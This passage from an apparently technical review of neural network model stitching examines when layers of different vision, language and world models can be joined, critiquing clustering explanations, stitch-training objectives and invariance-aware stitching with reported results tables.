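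At the last join, stitching again succeeds automatically, because one can use the network's own classifier, with its rows reordered, as $P$. At the early joins, greyscale digits always lost some accuracy, while plain colours sometimes reached 100% even before the first block. Colours form clusters from the start, since a red patch differs from a green one in every pixel. Handwritten digits don't, because two 7s can share fewer pixels than a 7 and a 1, and it takes several layers to bring all the 7s together. For the same architecture cut at the same place, success therefore depended on how clustered the stitching data were at that point.

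This is the best evidence for the clustering explanation, because so little else varies. Smith and colleagues suggest that uneven clustering in the early layers causes the losses, but they didn't measure it. Plain colours, unlike digits, also have no spatial detail for a 1×1 convolution to rearrange, which could explain part of the contrast.

### Two opposite depth trends

Accuracy fell as the cut moved deeper in the experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Csiszárik and colleagues, most clearly with the Places and ImageNet senders, but it rose steeply in the birdsong experiment. The experiments differ in which network's task supplied the stitching data, and clustering explains much of why that difference reverses the trend.

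At the last join, a stitched model can do exactly as well as the best linear classifier, or linear probe, on the sender's activations. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached linear probes to every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a VGG19, the probe at layer 7 already reached 95% of the final accuracy. In the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, the activations for each class clustered more tightly, the cluster centres moved apart, and the activations ended up varying in about as many directions as there were classes.

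They then trained probes on the same networks to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never learned. Probe accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and declined inside it. Representing all cat images similarly helps a network recognise cats, but it also shrinks differences between cats that another task may depend on.

When the stitching data come from the receiver's task, the sender is processing unfamiliar classes, like those networks given CIFAR-100. Accuracy falls as the stitch moves deeper. At an early stitch, the sender's output still carries most of the detail in the image, and nearly all of the receiver remains to process it. By the late layers, the sender has compressed the data around the wrong classes, and the receiver has few layers left to recover what was lost.

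When the data come from the sender's task, accuracy rises as the cut moves later. At an early cut, the sender hasn't yet separated its classes, and the receiver's remaining layers learned to separate something else. By a late cut, the sender has grouped the data into tight clusters around the right classes, and the stitch only has to move those clusters. If both networks learned the same task, accuracy can stay high at every cut, because the receiver can finish separating the classes after an early cut and the sender has already separated them by a late one.

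The falling trend doesn't always hold. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tunnel experiments with 64 networks, testing each on eight unfamiliar datasets. In 39 of the networks, the penultimate layer kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on average, while in four it kept at least 95%. Training on more classes, on higher-resolution images and with altered copies of the images each reduced this drop in accuracy. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. A stitching curve should therefore fall less steeply when the sender was trained on varied data, though nobody appears to have tested this by stitching.

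The sender's clustering also doesn't explain all of the rising trend. The random clusters were equally tight at every join, with no sender improving them, and accuracy still climbed from about 4% to 100%. Some of the rise must come from the receiver's side, where a deeper cut leaves fewer layers to pass through and usually gives the stitch more channels on a smaller grid. The birdsong curve combines this effect with the sender's growing separation of its classes. Inserting random clusters into the birdsong receiver at each join would show how much of that curve's rise does not depend on ImageNet features.

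### What clustering does not explain

Above all, clustering doesn't explain why early layers stitch well on the receiver's own task. An ImageNet receiver performed almost as well as the control when its sender was a Places network cut after the second convolutional layer. An ImageNet sender did nearly as well at its first joins with a receiver trained on faces. Neither sender had gathered the receiver's classes into clusters by that point, and Bansal and colleagues note that early layers are poorly separable in general. The receiver had to do most of the classification, and it needed visual detail that a 1×1 convolution can't supply if the sender lacks it.

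The two sets of early features must therefore share something that an affine map can align. Both networks may have learned the same features, or both may have kept most of the image's content, so that a stitch can nearly undo the first layers, as Hernandez and colleagues suggest for untrained senders. Clustering doesn't show which explanation is right. The rotated digits may offer a way to measure how closely features must match for a join to work. If stitching succeeds with the true labels but fails with shifted ones, moving clusters around isn't enough to join the networks.

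The middle joins remain the least understood. The algebra shows that the receiver's training is irrelevant at the end of the network, but Hernandez and colleagues' untrained receivers generally failed at earlier joins, even with trained senders. Trained layers must have some property that lets a stitch send unfamiliar clusters through them to the right outputs. Smith and colleagues reasonably describe the stitch and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe", but this doesn't identify that property. Their direct test of cluster width covers two receivers at a single join. A stronger test would measure cluster width at every join for many pairs of networks and check whether it predicts stitched accuracy better than task similarity does.

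## Do large pretrained models with different training data stitch together?

Large vision models trained on different images with different objectives usually stitch together if the stitch is trained the right way. Mai and colleagues tested this on four vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad image collections as a starting point for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. All four are 24-layer transformers. At least three of them were trained on images collected online, so their training data differ but are still related.

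The main test was to sort satellite images into 62 classes, such as airfields, ports and hospitals. None of the models came with a classifier for these classes, so Mai and colleagues trained a linear one on each model's final features. Without stitching, these classifiers labeled 46.7% of images correctly with DINOv2 and 53.5% with SigLIP 2.

### Training the stitch

Direct matching and task loss matching, the usual methods, both had problems. Mai and colleagues therefore tried a third method, final feature matching. It passes the sender's activations through the stitch and the receiver's frozen late layers, then compares the result with what the intact receiver computes for the same image:

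$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\leq \ell}(x))\big) - B(x) \big\|^2,$$

where $B(x)$ stands for the receiver's final features, not its class scores. Like direct matching, this needs no labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver. In the first two rows, labels served only to train the linear classifier.

| Training of the stitch | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
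|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Final feature matching | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Task loss | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Final feature matching, then task loss | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

(The paper prints the 59.8 at layer 6 as 55.8 in two other places.)

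Direct matching made the activations at the join almost identical to the receiver's own, but the final features still differed noticeably, especially after early joins. The frozen layers can amplify a small mismatch. Direct matching also fits details that don't affect the output. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Guijt, Thierens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU, a common non-linearity that turns every negative number into zero, so differences among negative activations have no effect if a ReLU follows the join.

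Task loss matching worked well at late layers but failed badly at early ones. Mai and colleagues attribute the early failures to how far the training signal must travel. The error at the output has to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach a randomly initialized stitch at layer 2.

The 51.4% in the second row supports them. It comes from a stitch of the same form at the same join, so a much better stitch existed and task loss matching did not find it. Starting from a direct-matching stitch didn't help at layer 2 either. That stitch gave 49.4% with a linear probe, but after further training on the task loss the model was at 33.1%.

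### Stitched and self-stitched models

The best stitched models reach 72%, far above both linear probes. Much of that gain comes from adapting to satellite images, since the stitch was trained on them and the frozen models were not. Mai and colleagues therefore stitched each model to itself, using the same kind of stitch, training and data.

They report that stitching two different models beats self-stitching by 0.7 to 5.5 points across three classification datasets: the satellite images, 106 species of moths and butterflies, and 102 aircraft models. This range matches the layer 22 results when the baseline is the self-stitched receiver, except for one aircraft result that is 0.2 points below that baseline. Compared with the better of the two self-stitched models, the difference at layer 22 ranges from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.3.

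The largest of these, 2.3 points, is for satellite images with SigLIP 2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver. The stitched model got 163 images right that self-stitched DINOv2 got wrong, and the reverse was true for 126 images. The net gain of 37 images is about $37/\sqrt{163+126} \approx 2.2$ standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The gaps at layer 6 are bigger, up to 15 points on the moths and butterflies, but I would not trust them. On satellite images, self-stitched DINOv2 scores 41.5% at layer 6 and self-stitched SigLIP 2 scores 50.5%, both worse than the same models without a stitch. A stitch that left the activations unchanged would have avoided this loss, so self-stitching, the control, seems to have the training problem it was meant to help rule out.

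Results for all four models at layer 22 give a clearer picture. The table shows accuracy on satellite images in per cent.

| Sender | DINOv2 receiver | DINOv3 receiver | SigLIP 2 receiver | CLIP receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 72.4 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 72.2 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| CLIP | 64.0 | – | 62.9 | 60.7 |

Accuracy depends mostly on the sender. CLIP does poorly as a sender with any receiver, but works fine as a receiver. This is expected from the algebra of the last join, since only two of the receiver's layers remain after it and the classifier that follows them is new.

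But in every row the self-stitched model performs worst, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that stitching combines the complementary strengths of two models. All of the stitched model's information about a particular image has to come through the sender, so the receiver can only contribute better processing.

The gain could also come from the extra training signal a second network provides, rather than from the receiver's frozen layers. During final feature matching, a stitch between different models learns to match a second network's features, while a self-stitch is trained to match those of its own network and so has nothing to learn. Training a self-stitched DINOv2 to match SigLIP 2's final features, before introducing the labels, would distinguish between these two explanations.

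### Could rearranged clusters explain the success?

The number of classes doesn't settle this. Smith and colleagues got an ImageNet network to sort a thousand clusters of random noise, so a stitch that moves clusters around could easily handle 62 or 106 classes. Mai and colleagues also tested segmentation, which assigns one of 150 categories to each part of an image, but they again trained a new linear classifier.

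Final feature matching is harder to explain that way, because each image's final features must match those the receiver would produce, so the stitch can't map a class to an arbitrary location. When DINOv2 was stitched into SigLIP 2 at layer 2, with nearly all of SigLIP 2 still to run, the combined model came within 2.1 points of intact SigLIP 2.

Mai and colleagues also trained stitches on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite photographs. With such a stitch at layer 22, the DINOv2-to-SigLIP 2 model scored 53.8% on satellite images, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on satellite images.

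They take this as a sign of "a fundamental alignment between the representation spaces" of the two models, which is a stronger claim than that the combination is useful. The evidence for alignment is decent but incomplete. A newly trained classifier can use features in almost any arrangement, so its accuracy shows that information survived the join but doesn't establish that it arrived in the form the receiver normally gets. Running the same test with an untrained receiver would show how much the trained late layers matter.

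### When a stitch fails

A low score alone doesn't prove that two networks are incompatible. Csiszárik and colleagues had already shown this in small networks, where training a stitch from a random start could get stuck. They also averaged the weights of pairs of successful stitches. At most layers the average worked about as well as either stitch, but at the first three it did not, even though the individual stitches were accurate. Training had evidently found separate solutions at those layers, so a single run explores only some of the possible solutions.

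The form of the stitch also matters. An affine stitch came within four points of Mai and colleagues' two-layer non-linear stitch at 11 of the 12 joins they compared. At the other join, from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 2, the affine stitch scored 26.1% and the non-linear one 51.7%. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) used non-linear stitches and resized the activation grids to connect the early layers of a ResNet-50 to the late layers of Swin-Tiny, a small transformer. The stitched network was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as the original networks.

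Success with a more flexible stitch is weaker evidence that the models were already compatible, because that inference assumes the stitch is too weak to create compatibility itself. More flexibility also doesn't always help. Mai and colleagues' most flexible stitch, which could also move information between positions, did worse than the two-layer network at 10 of the 12 joins.

The birdsong stitches failed at the early joins, where task loss matching also failed for the foundation models, so the training method may be partly responsible. Final feature matching offers no obvious remedy, though, because it trains the stitch to imitate the receiver's response to the stitching data, and a birdsong network has no useful response to a photograph of a shark.

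### Images into a language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) joined image networks to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They kept GPT-J and each image network frozen, and trained one linear layer to convert the image network's output into vectors of the size GPT-J uses to represent each piece of text. They placed these vectors before the words "A picture of" and had GPT-J complete the caption.

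They chose image networks with different exposure to language. BEIT was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images, a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's class labels, and CLIP was trained on full captions. An untrained ResNet-50 served as a control. The caption score in the table is higher when a caption shares more informative words with captions written by people. The last column gives the share of photographs, covering 50 kinds of animal, whose captions named the right animal.

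| Image network | Caption score | Right animal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| BEIT (images only) | 18.9 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 (class labels) | 28.5 | 43% |
| CLIP (captions) | 43.9 | 59% |

The result with the untrained network shows that GPT-J and the stitch can't perform the task alone. But in another control, GPT-J correctly answered 37.0% of questions about images with four worked examples in the prompt and no image input. Adding the trained ResNet-50 raised accuracy only to 39.2%, and adding BEIT instead lowered it to 31.7%.

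Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models learn conceptual spaces with a similar structure, and that including language in the vision model's training makes the match closer. Their evidence for the second claim is that training BEIT further on class labels raised its caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. But a network receives class labels as numbers, not words. The further training taught BEIT to sort images into categories that happen to have names, which also produces class clusters.

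Clusters of image features would be enough for naming animals, since an affine map could send the centres of 50 clusters to any 50 word vectors. When a caption named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one, which Merullo and colleagues interpret as a transfer of coarser concepts. Clusters could also explain these mistakes. If BEIT places hippos close to elephants, a hippo image that falls near the elephant cluster will be captioned "elephant" whether or not GPT-J also keeps the two words close together.

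Full captions combine objects, properties and relations in countless ways, so they need more than a single label from a fixed list of whole-image clusters. A dictionary that maps each visual feature to its word could supply them, and an affine map can implement such a dictionary even if the two vocabularies don't resemble each other. One could test this by adapting Smith and colleagues' rotated labels to captioning, swapping animal names consistently throughout the training captions, so that hippos become "zebras", and training a new stitch. If it worked equally well, the captions wouldn't depend on a shared arrangement of animal concepts.

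### Inside the frozen language model

Later studies looked at what happens to the image vectors once they enter the language model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, again with a linear stitch and frozen networks. They then applied sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. The autoencoders had learned these features from the language model's activations on text, so a poor description would mean that the model represented the image vectors differently from text.

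The descriptions were poor in the early layers and became good only around layer 18 of 26. The language model's own layers did much of the conversion from pictures to something resembling words, which the linear stitch had not done at the input. This makes it harder to attribute the success to a match that existed between the two networks before stitching.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did the same on a far larger scale in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* and viewed the stitch more favourably. They connected the image encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a non-linear stitch with 50 million parameters. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77.

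Yet a linear probe could already distinguish objects from background in the stitch's output, and all of GLM-5.2's layers together barely improved on this. Lee and colleagues conclude that the stitch supplies the concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. Both studies therefore find that image vectors work even though they do not initially resemble text. Similarly, Balogh and Jelasity found abnormal activations in accurate stitched classifiers.

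The scores in the next table are percentages of questions answered correctly by GLM-5.2.

| Test | Guessing | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions on academic subjects) | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

The middle column matters most for interpreting the last one because much of the 56.8% comes from what GLM-5.2 can work out from the question alone, not from the stitch.

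An arbitrary assignment of clusters could not handle this task, because part of the training used competition mathematics problems shown only as images, and no finite set of clusters could represent every possible problem. But the encoder came from a model that already combined images with text, so the result provides little evidence about whether vision and language models converge independently. Lee and colleagues mostly study which visual abilities a small stitch can add.

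One of their side results bears on convergence. To find a good starting point for the stitch, they fitted affine maps from Kimi's word vectors to those of several Qwen3 language models, using 95,369 tokens that the vocabularies share. The best maps left a relative squared error of 0.77 to 0.89, where predicting zero for everything would give 1. At least at the input layer, these language models are far from affine copies of one another.

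*SAVERA* (2026) tackles the harder case of connecting DINOv2, an encoder trained without language, to the language model Vicuna. Its trained parts are non-linear and reconstruct images and text separately, and the design doesn't require image and text activations to be the same.

### World models

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* tests stitching in models used to choose actions rather than name things. The researchers trained six-layer networks to predict the encoding of the next video frame from earlier frames and an action. The networks were trained on the same environments but received frames from different frozen encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2) or MAE, which had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small non-linear network at the join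 and another at the output. A planner used the combined model to choose actions. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal in two simulated navigation tasks.

| Model | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, intact | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP, intact | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE, intact | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP → DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 → MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
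| SigLIP → MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE → DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE → SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Rearranged clusters can't account for the successes, because the model has to predict a whole grid of continuous values and there are no classes to reassign. The planner also feeds each prediction back in to make the next, so errors build up. But both predictors had learned the dynamics of the same environment, so this tests different inputs, not unrelated tasks.

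The losses are also larger than the paper's summary suggests. In Wall, SigLIP's success rate falls from 0.86 to 0.62 when DINOv2's early layers replace its own, a drop too large to count as a low penalty by any of the usual standards. The paper divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two intact rates, giving 0.62 / (0.90 × 0.86) = 0.80. This measure is generous, because two models that each succeed half the time would get a perfect score if their combination succeeded a quarter of the time.

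The paper attributes the collapse with MAE as the sender to MAE being weaker on Wall, since a stitch can't supply what the sender lacks. This can't fully explain the collapse, because intact MAE solves more than half of the Wall tasks with the same early layers. Either the other receivers need something that MAE's own late layers don't, or the stitch was trained badly. We can't determine which from results with only one training method.

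The researchers claim that the models' representations share a structure for how environments change, but they limit the claim to this design and a handful of simulated tasks. A receiver with untrained layers would be a valuable comparison, because only three layers are frozen, and the two trained non-linear networks around them might be doing some of the predicting.

### Combining models without sharing data

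Some researchers stitch networks only because the result is useful. Guijt and colleagues considered hospitals that can exchange trained networks but not patient data. They used networks that outline the lower bowel in pelvic MRI scans from two Dutch hospitals, and networks that outline polyps in endoscopy images from two public collections. Each network was trained on data from only one hospital or collection.

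On the larger endoscopy collection, the network trained on the smaller one scored about 0.15 lower than the network trained on that collection, on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On the smaller collection, the gap between the local network and the one trained elsewhere was only 0.03. Averaging the two networks' outputs improved robustness but hurt results for whoever had the larger dataset.

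Guijt and colleagues recovered much of that loss by also connecting the networks at one intermediate depth. There, an affine stitch mapped each network's activations into the other's activation space, where they were averaged with that network's own activations and passed to its next layer. The best position was usually a little past halfway. Stitches in the first part of the network had little effect, and the last possible position was consistently the worst.

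The training method mattered here too when many stitches were active at once. Stitches trained only by direct matching degraded the network, while those also trained to limit errors in later activations kept it close to its original performance. With only a few stitches active, the two methods did about equally well.

The stitches learned to reproduce the other network's activations without seeing the labels, so they could not succeed by arbitrarily assigning activations to the task's two classes, region and background. Their success is still weaker evidence of compatibility than success with an ordinary stitch, because each network also processes the image itself and the borrowed activations only supplement its own. Guijt and colleagues claim a better combined model but make no claim about convergence.

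Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also have a practical aim in *BioX-Bridge*. They connect frozen models for different body signals, such as heart recordings from a clinic and pulse readings from a watch, so that a model built for one signal can work with the other. Their training method resembles final feature matching. Using unlabelled recordings of both signals taken together, they train the stitch to make the receiver's final features match those it computes from its usual signal. The two signals come from the same body at the same time, so they share information regardless of how the two models learned to use it.

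## Can the test be changed so that it tells unrelated networks apart?

Researchers have changed the target that the stitch learns to reproduce and, more recently, the images it learns from. Changing only the target exposes some mismatches but misses others in the deep layers. Changing both gives a test that distinguishes image classifiers that rely on different cues, though its scores depend on artificial images whose quality is hard to judge.

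### Replacing task loss with direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because task loss matching failed two simple checks. Each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. When two networks differ only in their random start, each layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the other network. They stitched the layers of ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers in every combination and counted how often the expected layer scored highest. The table gives the results in per cent.

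| Measure | Within a ResNet-18 | Within a transformer | Between ResNet-18s | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

(Direct matching has two rows because it yields two scores: the stitched model's accuracy, and the distance that remains between the stitched activations and the receiver's own.)

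Even within a single network, task loss matching picked the wrong layer for 29 of the 80 ResNet layers and 91 of the 120 transformer layers. These stitches all started from the direct-matching solution, which picks the correct layer, so training on the labels must have moved them away from it.

In one extreme case, the output of a ResNet-18's eighth and last block could replace the output of its first. The stitched network ran blocks two through eight twice and still matched the intact network's accuracy to two decimal places. The reverse stitch, which skips those seven blocks, kept only 40% of that accuracy. This fits the clustering explanation, since the last block has already grouped the images by class and the first has not.

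The detectors for abnormal activations perfectly separated the output of the eighth-to-first stitch from the network's normal activations, with a score of 1.00. When the first block replaced itself, the score was 0.55, little better than guessing. One stitch near the end of the network scored 0.10. Its activations were also abnormal, but in the opposite direction, because the detector rated them as more typical than the genuine ones.

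Late convolutional layers have smaller grids than early ones, and this mismatch might have caused these results. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout. Task loss matching could still stitch distant layers together, and the activations were still abnormal.

The layer-picking check makes task loss matching look somewhat worse than it is. In the ResNet-18 just described, 23 of the 64 combinations of layers had a relative accuracy that rounds to 1.00, so a wrong layer may have scored higher than the right one by only a fraction of a percentage point. A defender of functional similarity could call these ties, on the grounds that any layer whose output works for the task is similar enough, but that would make a network's last block as good a match for its first block as the first block itself, which is not what most people mean by similar representations.

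Direct matching also did well on a more gradual test. Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more directions of variation from a layer's activations and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. Across six combinations of network type and dataset, the rank correlation between the score and the accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. In a second test, which compared layers across independently trained networks, the two measures did about equally well.

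Probe accuracy is a poor way to tell cues apart, though, because a probe could classify the matched coloured digits equally well from colour or from shape. The result shows that direct matching detects when a layer loses useful information, but not that it detects when two layers hold different information. Between transformers, direct matching by accuracy found the right layer only 11.9% of the time, hardly more often than a random choice would.

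Balogh and Jelasity add that task loss matching is still suitable for showing a lack of similarity. This is reasonable in principle, because a pair that fails the more lenient test should also fail the stricter one. In practice, a pair may fail only because training did not find a good stitch.

### Why direct matching can still miss a difference in cues

The algebra of class clusters predicts where direct matching will go wrong. Suppose that the sender and the receiver both classify the stitching images correctly, one by colour and the other by shape, and that both have gathered each class into a tight cluster. The sender puts images of class $k$ near a centroid $\mu_k$ and the receiver puts them near $\nu_k$. An affine map that sends every $\mu_k$ to $\nu_k$ then gives

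$$s(A_{\leq \ell}(x)) \approx \nu_k \approx B_{\leq \ell}(x)$$

for every image $x$ of class $k$. Direct matching reports a close match, and nothing in the calculation depends on which cue produced either cluster. The stitched activations are also perfectly normal for the receiver, so a detector would raise no alarm.

At earlier joins, where the clusters are looser, the activations still reflect what each network extracts from an image, so direct matching is more likely to reveal the difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues found this pattern when the sender relied on a pixel shortcut and the receiver did not. Direct matching often gave low similarity in the earlier layers, but the score rose again in the deeper layers of the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and in the last layer of two vision transformers.

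The trouble again comes from stitching data in which the cues never conflict. An experimenter who knows both cues can construct images in which they conflict, but in most real comparisons nobody knows what the cues are.

### Images that the sender represents identically

Athanasiadis and colleagues instead search for the images by computer, in a method they call invariance-aware stitching. A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its activations. For example, a colour network might be invariant to swapping one digit for another. Invariance-aware stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's activations, as ordinary stitching does, but also whether the receiver is invariant to the same changes as the sender.

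They took the key idea from *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which used CKA rather than stitching. Two different inputs are identically represented at a layer if the network maps them to almost the same activations. For a real image $x$ and a sender cut after layer $\ell$, the set of such inputs is

$$\mathrm{IRI}(x) = \left\{\, x' : \frac{\lVert A_{\leq \ell}(x') - A_{\leq \ell}(x)\rVert}{\lVert A_{\leq \ell}(x)\rVert} \leq \rho \,\right\},$$

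where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. The division makes the tolerance relative, so that layers with large activations don't face a stricter standard.

The test then works as follows.

1. For each real training image $x$, start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels for 200 steps, each time bringing its activations in the sender closer to those of $x$. The result is the synthetic image $x'$.
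2. Run $x'$ through the intact receiver and record the response $B(x')$.
3. Run $x'$ through the sender, the stitch and the receiver's late layers, and train the stitch until this output matches $B(x')$.
4. Give the stitched model and the intact receiver the same real test images, and measure how often they agree.

One line of approximations shows what a high score requires:

$$F(x) \approx F(x') \approx B(x') \overset{?}{\approx} B(x).$$

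The sender's activations for $x$ and $x'$ are nearly the same, so the stitched model $F$ gives nearly the same output for both, whatever the stitch does. Training makes $F(x')$ match $B(x')$. The stitched model can therefore match the receiver on the real image only if the receiver responds to $x$ and $x'$ in the same way.

### A colour-reading sender and a digit-reading receiver

In the coloured-digit example from Smith and colleagues, the sender reads colours and the receiver reads digits. Ordinary stitching data shows every 0 on red, so the stitch learns to map activations for red to the answer "0", and it is never wrong on that data.

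A synthetic image now replaces a real red 0. The search starts from noise and changes the pixels until the colour network's activations match. In a deep layer those activations depend mostly on the background, so the search can come close to matching them without drawing a 0, and it will probably stop at a reddish patch of noise. The digit network still has to classify that patch, for example as an 8. The stitch then learns to turn the activations for red into an 8. When the stitched model is given a real red 0 in the final step, it outputs "8", while the intact digit network outputs "0".

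The digit network's response to red noise no longer depends on a digit, so the stitched model should agree with the receiver about as often as guessing would. This holds whichever wrong answer the digit network gives, even if the answer changes each time.

If the sender is instead a second digit network, the search has to reproduce whatever that network uses to recognise a 0. If both networks use the same strokes, the receiver also recognises a 0 in the synthetic image, and the stitch learns the right answer.

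The result depends on the depth of the join. Near the input, even a colour network preserves the outline of the digit, so the search has to reproduce the outline to match the activations, and the mismatched pair should pass. The score should fall in later layers, as the colour network discards the digit. In their experiments on photographs, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that agreement under the new test mostly fell steadily with depth.

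### What the stitch has to reproduce

They compared four objectives for training the stitch, each with ordinary and with synthetic images.

| Objective | Target for the stitched model |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | The true class |
| Soft labels | The intact receiver's class probabilities |
| Direct matching | The receiver's activations at the join |
| Functional latent alignment | The receiver's activations at the join and at later layers |

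Functional latent alignment is their own proposal. It runs the stitched activations through the receiver's frozen layers and compares them with the receiver's normal activations along the way. If $B_{\ell \to j}$ stands for the receiver's layers from the join up to layer $j$, the objective is in outline

$$\min_s \; \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\, \big\lVert B_{\ell \to j}\big(s(A_{\leq \ell}(x))\big) - B_{\leq j}(x) \big\rVert,$$

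where $j$ runs over chosen layers from the join to the last one before the classifier. The first term is direct matching. The later terms penalise small errors at the join that the frozen layers would amplify, the problem that spoiled direct matching in large vision models. Because the sum stops before the class scores, neither the labels nor the receiver's final answers guide the stitch.

Hard labels can't reveal the mismatch, even with synthetic images. The label attached to $x'$ is the label $y$ of the original $x$, so training minimises

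$$\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x'),\, y\big) \approx \mathrm{CE}\big(F(x),\, y\big).$$

This is ordinary task loss matching with a little added error, and it doesn't use the intact receiver's response to $x'$. In the coloured-digit example, the red noise would be labelled 0, and the stitch would learn to turn red into 0 just as before. The synthetic images are informative under the other three objectives because those take their targets from the intact receiver.

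The measure of success also changes from accuracy to agreement with the receiver. If $F(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the two models' class probabilities written as vectors, the score for one image is

$$\frac{F(x) \cdot B(x)}{\max\big(F(x)\cdot F(x),\; B(x)\cdot B(x)\big)}.$$

The score is 1 when the receiver and the stitched model give identical probabilities. If the receiver is certain of one class out of ten and the stitched model spreads its probability evenly, the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 1, so the score is 0.1. Without the division, images on which both models are confident would dominate the average.

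Taking the targets from the receiver already rules out arbitrarily pairing sharks with birdsong. It also rules out clusters of random noise, because they don't come from images that the intact receiver could respond to. The synthetic images matter for the harder cases, where both networks give sensible answers to the same photographs.

### Shortcut senders and ImageNet senders

In the clearest experiment, the sender had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by small blocks of pixels that marked the class, and the receiver had learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. With ordinary stitching, the two networks looked similar in the deep layers under every objective, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. When stitching used synthetic images and targets from the receiver, agreement dropped to chance.

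This is a good test because the experimenters knew the networks used different cues. The trends were similar for VGG-16, two sizes of vision transformer, and larger images from 100 ImageNet classes.

Another sender was trained on low-resolution images from ten ImageNet classes, and the receiver was again a CIFAR-10 network. These two networks differ less clearly, because both learned from photographs of everyday things. In the first version of the study, from May 2025, Athanasiadis and colleagues used functional latent alignment to stitch such a pair on ordinary images. With the ImageNet network cut just before its classifier, the stitched model classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A CIFAR-10 network stitched to itself did about as well when the stitch skipped its first five joins.

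So features learned for one set of classes were useful for another, but much less useful than the receiver's own. With synthetic images, agreement fell more sharply than under ordinary stitching for pairs expected to be less similar, such as networks trained on different classes. There is no independent way to tell how sharply it should fall for such a pair.

The first version also qualifies Balogh and Jelasity's explanation of why a late layer can replace an early one but not the reverse. They blamed training on the labels, but functional latent alignment uses no labels and showed the same one-way pattern. The pattern grew stronger as the objective included more of the receiver's later layers. Averaging the scores for the two directions was enough to make most layers match themselves again.

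### Cues that neither network had seen

Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried the new test on the class markers they had added only to the stitching images. Each marker covered 4×4 pixels. In some versions it was a coloured square, and in others a patch of noise whose position indicated the class.

Their explanation of the results changed between versions. In the first, they blamed training on the output, because stitches trained by direct matching or functional latent alignment were much less likely to use the position markers. Both kinds still used them when a deep layer of an ImageNet network fed a CIFAR-10 network. The later version gives less support to relying on any objective alone, because with ordinary images, stitches trained with any of the four were liable to use the markers.

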